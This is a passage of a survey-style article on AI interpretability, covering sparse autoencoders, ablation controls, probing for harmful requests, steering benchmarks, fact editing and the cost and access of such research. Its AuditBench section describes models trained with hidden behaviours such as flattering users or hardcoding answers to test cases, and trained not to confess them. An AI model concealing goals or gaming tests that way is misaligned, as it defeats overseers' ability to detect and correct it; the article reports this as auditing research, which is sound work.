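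The classic case is OpenAI's 2024 dictionary for GPT-4, which has 16 million features at a single layer and scored 98.2% on the first scale but only about 10% on the second. The newer figures, 8–27%, come from decomposing the parameters of a whole but far smaller model, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no other method with a published figure on the second scale, so nobody can say how much the field has improved since 2024.

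The compute scale can also make an explanation look worse than it is. Where the training curve is nearly flat, a small random error in every reconstruction greatly lowers the compute figure, even if the explanation has missed no mechanism. A low figure means that the reconstruction has lost performance, but the cause could be missing knowledge or noise. Researchers can find out which by checking where the loss rises. An increase concentrated on rare names and facts would suggest missing knowledge.

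### Removing parts together or in any combination

A claim that a few parts produce some behaviour usually rests on ablation. In the common test, researchers remove everything outside the proposed circuit at once and check that the behaviour survives. If 20 parts lie outside the circuit, there are 1,048,576 ways to choose which of them to remove, and this test covers only one. It can't detect two parts outside the circuit that cancel each other out, because it removes both.

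Whether a circuit passes a test can also depend on what replaces a removed activation, which may be zero, the activation's average or its value from another text. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid choosing a replacement by scaling down pieces of the weights instead, and they require any combination of removals to preserve the output.

Even the stricter test can accept two different explanations of the same behavior. Suppose two parts, A and B, each raise the score of the correct token by 5 when on alone, and also raise it by only 5 when on together. A circuit that contains only A passes whatever happens to B, as long as A stays on, and a circuit that contains only B passes in the same way. Researchers can discover this only by also removing the parts they kept. If they remove only A, the score doesn't change, and they may wrongly conclude that A does nothing. They have to remove A and B separately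 and together to see that each is a backup for the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, including in networks with random weights. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always help, since A and B are equally small. Swapping activations between two inputs separates rival explanations better than removal does, but two rival explanations can still both score highly.

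The evidence for many published circuits therefore shows only that certain parts are enough to produce a behaviour when the rest of the network is in one artificial state. It doesn't show that the other parts contribute nothing in normal use, or that no other circuit would do as well. The circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models have somewhat better support, because removing only the circuit severely harmed the behaviour, although that test also removed a whole set of parts at once.

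A circuit doesn't need to survive every possible combination of removals, since a thorough enough search can make harmless noise add up. As a practical standard, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing the removals that researchers might actually want to make, on the kinds of text they care about. If an explanation is meant to guide edits to a model, these tests would include partial changes to several parts at once.

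### Controls for a convincing claim

What a researcher needs to check depends on the claim, but the failures above suggest some minimum controls:

- **For a claim that features are meaningful,** run the whole analysis on networks with random weights and report the difference in scores. With 20 random networks, a trained network that beats them all has a result that would occur by chance about once in 21 times. Random weights are a low bar, so a partly trained version of the model is a useful further comparison.
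- **For a claim about one feature or subcomponent,** repeat the training with other seeds and report how often it returns. If only the surrounding region returns, the claim should be about the region.
- **For a feature used as a detector,** look for cases where it should be active but isn't. Reading only the texts that activate it can't reveal absorption.
- **For a claim to have explained a model or a layer,** give the compute recovered alongside the loss, and report which kinds of token the reconstruction predicts worse.
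- **For a circuit,** remove the other parts in many combinations, including ones chosen to do damage, then remove the circuit's own parts and search for rivals that pass the same tests. If several do, publish them all.

Descriptions of neurons need such controls too. A neuron doesn't change with the seed of a helper network, but a language model can write a plausible description of a neuron even in a random network. Tests of neuron descriptions would be more convincing if they also reported scores from an untrained copy of the network being described.

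## Do the recovered parts beat simpler methods in use?

Features or subcomponents could pass every control and still have little practical value. To find out, researchers use them to detect a behaviour, change it or discover it, and compare the results with those of cheaper methods. The usual alternatives are:

- a linear probe, which detects one concept chosen in advance. Researchers collect activations x from texts that do and don't contain the concept, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it isn't
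- prompting, which means telling a model in words what to do, or asking it whether a text contains the concept
- ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour
- reading the training data to find what could have taught the model a behaviour.

A probe also looks inside the network, but it is quick to train and doesn't require any account of what else the network represents.

### Detecting harmful requests

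In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help detect users who want to do harm. They mainly wanted to know how well a detector works on unfamiliar data, where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

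The training data combined harmless requests with harmful ones, some of which had jailbreaks added. Some of the harmless requests contained harmful-sounding text but only asked the model to do something innocuous with it, such as count the words. The unfamiliar data came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single autoencoder feature was much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used up to about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders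 further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Some of the missing information was in the autoencoder's leftover error. If x̂ is the reconstruction of x, a probe's reading divides into two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

Suppose a harmful request gives a reading of 2, with 1.2 from the reconstruction and 0.8 from the leftover error. A detector with a threshold of 1.5 would flag the request when applied to the original activations, but not when applied to the reconstruction alone. In the experiment, linear probes trained on reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when the data were familiar, but about 0.05 lower when the data were unfamiliar.

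Lost information may not be the whole explanation. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. Or the dictionary may have missed the right features. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which, but a probe found a useful direction that the autoencoder did not.

The autoencoders did help the team improve its data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two kinds of request. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the scores understate what the autoencoders contributed. These results and similar ones elsewhere led the team to change its strategy.

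### Detection with little data or bad labels

Harmful intent is only one concept, and autoencoders might do better on others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding autoencoder probes helps someone who already has five standard methods. They used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another, so that they couldn't try many autoencoders and report only those that did well by chance.

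With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by providing as few as two training examples or making one class rare. Adding autoencoder probes still did not improve average performance. When the researchers randomly flipped some labels and compared the probes directly, the autoencoder probes again did no better than an ordinary probe.

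Ordinary probes also generalised better than autoencoder probes on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. For example, a probe trained on historical figures might be tested on cartoon characters, or one trained on English text might be tested on another language. One autoencoder probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms improved its score on foreign-language text by 0.024, so some of the chosen features were accidental matches.

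According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, these results were "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had published a few months earlier. Some early advantages disappeared when the researchers improved the alternatives. For example, using every token of a text rather than only the last improved autoencoder probes, but it also improved ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic study that found autoencoders slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when features were combined across a text. In their own test of detecting harmful intent, combining information across the text helped only slightly.

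*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes, like sparse autoencoders, fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. Its experiments mix a few concepts at a time into a smaller space and test on combinations missing from training.

The earlier example of five features around a circle shows how this can happen. The activation is (0.19, 0.59) when A and C are on, and (0.31, 0.95) when only B is on. The first number, which measures how far the activation points in A's direction, is larger when A is off. No choice of direction and threshold can detect A correctly in every pair. Searching through the possible combinations would work if features were always fully on or off, because the activation has length 0.62 when A and C are on and length 1 when only B is on. Sparse coding, which the title recommends, is a search of this kind. It runs separately for each input instead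 of using a trained encoder, but it still needs the right dictionary.

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder together with a text classifier. Its features were easier to interpret and had more influence on the classifier's decisions than those from other methods of extracting concepts. These results don't overturn the earlier comparisons with linear probes.

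### Steering and AxBench

Turning up a feature made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but a user could also have asked it to pretend to be the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of method on 500 concepts and two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The researchers took the concepts from published labels of autoencoder features and had a language model write 144 training examples for each.

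To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model then scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes it zero. This penalises a method that makes the model mention the bridge constantly without answering the question.

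The table shows average scores, including those from a separate test of detecting the concepts in text. Difference in means uses the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering. LoReFT fine-tunes the model by learning a small change to the activations.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
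|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection. Prompting benefited most from a larger model. Its steering score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the autoencoders' score hardly changed.

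Some of the autoencoders' poor results came from bad labels. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels they used tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they used the training examples to choose a feature, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. But steering did not improve, so bad labels can't explain all of the poor results.

The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering, because the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that produces it. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to a pair of activations, while unrelated variation changes both by the same amount. The best detector reads the direction (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated variation. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second activation, which the concept doesn't do.

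Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underestimated autoencoders. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. For several of the sites, these features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their published labels did about as badly as before. Prompting still worked better than either set of features.

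The gap to fine-tuning may have narrowed less than this suggests. The LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, and the new concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The new method also needs labelled data, although one attraction of autoencoders is that they don't. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful in research than in products. For example, if steering with a feature has the effect expected from its label, the label is probably right.

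Prompting can't always replace steering. For example, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to suspect that it was being tested might have made it more suspicious. But Anthropic's researchers steered that model with a direction that didn't come from a dictionary.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

A probe or a steering prompt requires someone to name the concept first. In a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement explains most of the negative results. A reconstruction can't contain more information about a known concept than the original activations, so ordinary probes unsurprisingly detect such concepts better. But a probe can't suggest answers to an open question, such as what makes people click on a headline. With a dictionary, researchers can check which of thousands of features predict clicks and then read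 those features' labels. The answer might be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that nobody had thought to test.

The question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues found fits this argument. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in datasets without using an autoencoder, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Someone still has to choose what the probe detects, but they don't have to know in advance what is wrong with the data.

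Finding a hidden goal is a harder test of discovery. In the 2025 experiment with a planted goal, three of four teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. People also can't repeat such a search once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They taught some versions the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each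 version 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses.

With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools didn't look inside the model:

- Having the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside the format of a conversation, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's messages instead of its own gave 53.2%.
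- Supplying the first words of its answers gave 51.6%.

In each case, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts. Without those prompts, the three techniques were no better than ordinary conversation.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped in one case, where a version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools.

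Another version praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped to find this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model generated messages from made-up users who said they worked at Anthropic. These led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. This technique partly recovers the training data, so it may work less well for behaviour learned from less distinctive examples.

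The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed this clue. The results therefore measure how useful the tools were to this agent rather than how much information they contained.

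The benefit also depended on how the model had been trained. Tools that examined a model's internals helped most when the model had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A real hidden goal might be even harder to find, because a goal acquired gradually might not leave the traces that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour does.

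### Rewriting a fact in a weight matrix

Editing a model tests whether researchers understand its parts well enough to change them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact. To locate the fact, they took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and added noise to its subject until the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring the output of the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token recovered much of the right answer's probability, so they concluded that these layers retrieve facts.

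ROME treats an MLP layer's output matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the neuron activations for "Eiffel Tower", into a value that leads to "Paris". The researchers first find a new value v that leads to "Rome". In the simplest case, where k has length 1 and all directions are equally common among the other keys, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The added piece reads one direction and writes one direction, like a subcomponent in parameter decomposition. For the Eiffel Tower, W′k is exactly v. A subject with a perpendicular key is unaffected, but one whose key has an overlap of 0.3 with k receives 30% of the change. The full method therefore uses statistics from ordinary text to adjust the direction the added piece reads, so that outputs for common keys change as little as possible.

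ROME's success may not mean that the researchers had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared the results with the noise test. The strength of the test's result at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. The choice of layer was a much better predictor, whatever fact they were changing.

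One explanation is that layers add their outputs together in the residual stream. Suppose a later layer adds 2 to the score of "Paris", and an edit to an earlier layer adds 5 to the score of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the stored link to Paris is intact. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited location can control the answer, but not that the model stores the fact there. The same caution applies to Goodfire's hand edit of emoticons.

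### Did GPT-6 Astra understand the weights it edited?

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT reported in a research blog post that another language model could edit a model's weights, an approach they call weight-space programming. According to Franzen's *Like gene editing for neural networks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on 500 competition maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. It did this without training the model, by changing about 0.016% of the weights, or 131,072 numbers according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026).

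The same team had first tested whether Astra could read weights. 凤凰网 reports that Astra could identify which game each of several small, identically designed networks had learned to play. For a few small language models, it worked out from the middle layers alone whether the training text was Python code, English or Japanese in Roman letters. It also found attention heads that copy earlier text.

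The Qwen edit relied on some understanding of the weights, but not of how the model does mathematics. Before the edit, 93% of Qwen's answers reached the length limit, usually because the model was repeating itself. The MIT team attributes the improvement to Astra's removal of a direction associated with repetition from some of the weights. If u is such a direction, with length 1, one way to stop a matrix W from writing it is

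W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

which removes the part of every output that points along u. After the edit, only 33.1% of answers reached the limit. A model that finishes 7% of its answers can hardly score much above 7%, so the original score revealed little about its mathematical ability.

Astra also had practice problems and could test its ideas. In the best attempt, it ran Python code 80 times over 20.3 hours, and the researchers allowed it 50 rounds of evaluation, each of which could cover hundreds of problems. Some of its success may therefore have come from trial and error. To measure how much its reading of the weights contributed, researchers could compare its edits with the best of an equal number of edits to randomly chosen directions.

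Running the unedited Qwen with its long-form "thinking" mode off, a much simpler change, worked about as well as editing its weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the model scores 44–52% this way under the same length limit, and that off is the default setting. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) likewise reports that an audit recovered much of the performance by adjusting the settings. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, but this raised its maths score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Astra found and repaired a real fault in Qwen, but there is little sign that it can make a model better at mathematics by editing the weights.

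## What the analysis costs

Probes and prompts also take far less compute than dictionaries. In a hypothetical model whose residual stream has 10,000 numbers, a linear probe for one concept has 10,001 parameters. A dictionary of 10 million features for one layer has about 200 billion, because each feature needs 10,000 parameters to read the stream and another 10,000 to write to it.

Besides training the dictionary, researchers have to run the model to collect activations, store them, label the features and study how they interact. The model also performs worse when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

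### One layer of an invented model

Suppose the invented model has 100 layers with the usual proportions, or about 120 billion parameters. The dictionary for a single layer then has more parameters than the whole model. Running a network takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes roughly six. Running the model to collect activations therefore takes about 240 billion operations per token, and training the dictionary takes about 1.2 trillion.

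At two bytes per number, the activations for one token at one layer take up 20 kilobytes. A billion tokens fill 20 terabytes per layer, or 2 petabytes for all 100 layers. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, storing one layer's activations costs $400 a month, and storing the whole model's costs $40,000 a month.

Training dictionaries takes less compute than training the model, mainly because they train on much less text. If a 100-layer model trained on 10 trillion tokens and each layer's dictionary trained on 8 billion, the dictionaries together would take about 13% of the compute used to train the model. With 40 billion tokens per dictionary, the number OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, the share would be about 67%.

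### Published figures for dictionaries

The most detailed accounts come from Google DeepMind. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 including versions with different sparsity. The project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) also put this at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding compute used by a larger model to help train it.

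Each autoencoder needed fairly little compute. One with 131,000 features could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. The total compute was high because the team covered three places in every layer of two models, at several levels of sparsity.

Storage was a large expense too. The activations for eight billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes, at four bytes per number, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again once. Storing the activations saved money because the team reused them to train many autoencoders. If the settings had been fixed in advance, generating activations during training and discarding them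 could have been better. The disks also had to be fast, since training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte per second. The team built servers that let several training runs share the same data.

For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, five times the 2024 amount, and trained over a trillion parameters. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing all of that data for one month would cost $2.2 million.

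The resources needed for the 2024 dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to estimate because neither company has published the width of its model. If GPT-4's width were 10,000, its dictionary's 16 million features would need 320 billion parameters, and storing activations for the 40 billion training tokens would take 800 terabytes. At the same width, the largest Claude dictionary would have 680 billion parameters, about 440 billion of them in features that never activate. Anthropic estimates that a dictionary needs a billion live features to include very rare concepts. At this width, that would take 20 trillion parameters for one layer, about seven times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has.

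More compute also brings diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by about the same percentage. If the first tenfold increase cut the error from 1 to 0.8, the next would cut it only to 0.64. They also warned against simply aiming for the lowest error that the available compute allows. A dictionary is meant to provide features, and a larger one can reach a lower error more easily just because it has more capacity.

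### Features that span several layers

Cross-layer transcoders need more parameters than separate transcoders because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. In the invented model, a feature would write to about 50 layers on average. Separate transcoders with 10 million features per layer would have 20 trillion parameters in total, and a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features would have about 515 trillion. Doubling the number of layers would double the total for separate transcoders and roughly quadruple it for the cross-layer transcoder. In practice, researchers use far fewer features. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million in total.

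McDougall and colleagues reduced the arithmetic with code that exploits most features being inactive, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Memory still grew with the square of the number of layers, and they had to split the weights across many devices. They also started training from existing single-layer models. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

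### Taking the parameters apart

Parameter decomposition has so far taken a lot of compute relative to the size of the model. Goodfire's four-layer model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues used about 13 billion to decompose it. Their helper network has eight times as many parameters as the model, so training it on a quarter as many tokens took about twice the compute used to train the model. This estimate leaves out the subcomponents and the masked runs of the model. VPD does about four masked runs on each batch of text, one with random masks and three to search for damaging ones. The transcoders that the team trained for comparison used only 500 million tokens each.

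The ratio could be much lower for a larger model. If 13 billion tokens were enough to train a helper network eight times the size of the hypothetical model, that training would take about 1% of the compute used to train the model itself on 10 trillion tokens. However, a larger model might need far more text. The paper's results don't show whether it would, because the largest model decomposed has only 67 million parameters.

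The analysis also has to be tuned for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually have to change, three of which typically take the most work. Using ten full training runs to find good values would take ten times as much compute as one run. They suggest saving compute by decomposing a model only on the kind of text that researchers care about, but this would miss subcomponents that matter on other text.

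Sparse Weight Decomposition avoids most of this computation because it needs no helper network. The retraining for its full version of GPT-2 small used 16 million tokens, about 800 times fewer than VPD, although VPD's parts have to pass stricter tests.

Training a network to be sparse from the start means the network itself takes more computation to train and use. In the sparsest of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Ordinary hardware multiplies by the zeros as well, so at that sparsity a model with 10 million nonzero weights would take about as much arithmetic as a dense model with 10 billion weights.

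### The bill for descriptions

Analyzing neurons requires no helper network, but someone has to describe each neuron, and large models have millions. Descriptions that take more work cost more.

Bushnaq and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the 10,000 subcomponents that were active most often. Each prompt contained up to 30 passages of at most 41 tokens, annotated with importances and readings, along with tables of common tokens. The model returned a label of about eight words and a short explanation. If a prompt has 5,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000, including its reasoning, a label would cost about 2 cents at assumed prices of $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written.

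An agent that designs experiments and looks for counterexamples would cost more. The table assumes $1 per description, which is only a guess.

| Parts to describe | Number | At 2 cents each | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled subcomponents of Goodfire's four-layer model | 10,000 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 459,000 | $9,180 | $459,000 |
| Neurons of the invented model | 4 million | $80,000 | $4 million |
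| Live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, one layer | 12 million | $240,000 | $12 million |
| Features in dictionaries for all 100 layers of the invented model | 1 billion | $20 million | $1 billion |

If every description cost the same, describing the hypothetical model's features would cost 250 times as much as describing its neurons. That ratio would fall to 125 if researchers described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A feature might also need less investigation than a neuron, if dictionaries do produce units that are easier to interpret.

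Researchers who study neurons still have to run the model on a lot of text to learn what activates each neuron. Tigges and colleagues used a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Running the invented model on that much text would take a quarter of the compute needed to train one layer's dictionary on 8 billion tokens. Storage would be a smaller problem, because researchers could keep only the strongest examples for each neuron.

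Models that describe activations in words are expensive to use as well as to train. A natural-language autoencoder can generate roughly 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Describing every position of a 1,000-token text at one layer could therefore take 500,000 tokens, or $6 at the price above.

### Human time

Someone also has to work out how the labeled parts interact. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Its researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt took three hours, whether or not it succeeded, each useful explanation required about 12 hours. OpenAI's researchers needed about a day for each circuit in their weight-sparse models.

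Bushnaq and colleagues traced their graphs by hand for only a few prompts, and they hope to automate this work. Cammarata's team has already used agents to examine up to 100,000 attribution graphs. At three hours each, 100,000 graphs would take one person about 150 working years. However, no published study seems to compare how long a person and an agent take to explain the same graph equally well. People also have to spend time checking a sample of the agents' explanations.

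### The cost of using the results

A dictionary can require a lot of computation to use even after researchers have trained and labelled it. Computing the strengths of all 10 million features at one layer of the invented model would take about 200 billion operations per token, and the model itself takes 240 billion. Monitoring that layer would nearly double the computation needed to run the model. A company that wanted to watch only one feature could compute that feature alone, with about as many operations as a linear probe.

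Replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them lowers its performance. With the reconstruction from the GPT-4 dictionary, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Lieberum and colleagues found that the loss rose more when the reconstruction replaced the residual stream than when it replaced the output of an MLP or attention layer. They suggest this is because later layers depend on the whole stream, to which any one layer adds only a small part.

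Researchers usually avoid this loss by leaving the original model running and computing the features alongside it.

### Larger models and new ones

How quickly the cost grows with model size depends on the method. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 36 times as many neurons, so the cost of describing neurons grows more slowly than the model. A dictionary's size is proportional to the model's width times the number of features. If researchers kept the number of features per layer fixed, the total cost of the dictionaries would also grow more slowly than the model. But larger models probably represent more concepts, and including the rare ones could make the cost grow faster.

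A new model has new weights, so researchers normally have to collect activations, train autoencoders and label the resulting features again. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 3 less than a year and a half after releasing the autoencoders for Gemma 2. Variants of the same model take less work because researchers can adapt the autoencoders they already have, as McDougall and colleagues did for the chat versions of Gemma 3.

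Outsiders may wait a long time for tools built for the model they want to study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reported in October 2025 that there were no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, more than a year after both models were released.

Checking the results multiplies the compute needed again. To compare a trained network with 20 random ones, researchers have to train 21 sets of helper networks, and repeating the training with different seeds adds more. These controls are easy to run for a small model but could be impractical for a dictionary with hundreds of billions of parameters.

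### Who can afford it

A university group can afford to train a small autoencoder. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one for a language model took about 24 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, or about $50 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Most universities can't afford to train a full set for every layer of a large model, so academic research relies heavily on autoencoders that companies release for free.

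For the leading commercial models, access is a bigger obstacle than money, because only the developers have the weights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside organisations that would work with the company's internal resources: Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR. The last two test AI models for dangerous behaviour.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse the insides of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training data.

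The arrangement lets Goodfire try its methods on models that outsiders can't normally inspect, but the public may learn little from it. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Apollo has committed to two public reports, though confidential information may be redacted. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra work on interpretability but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

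Goodfire also has financial ties to the industry it studies. Anthropic is one of its backers, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz, summarizing the reporting, says Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.
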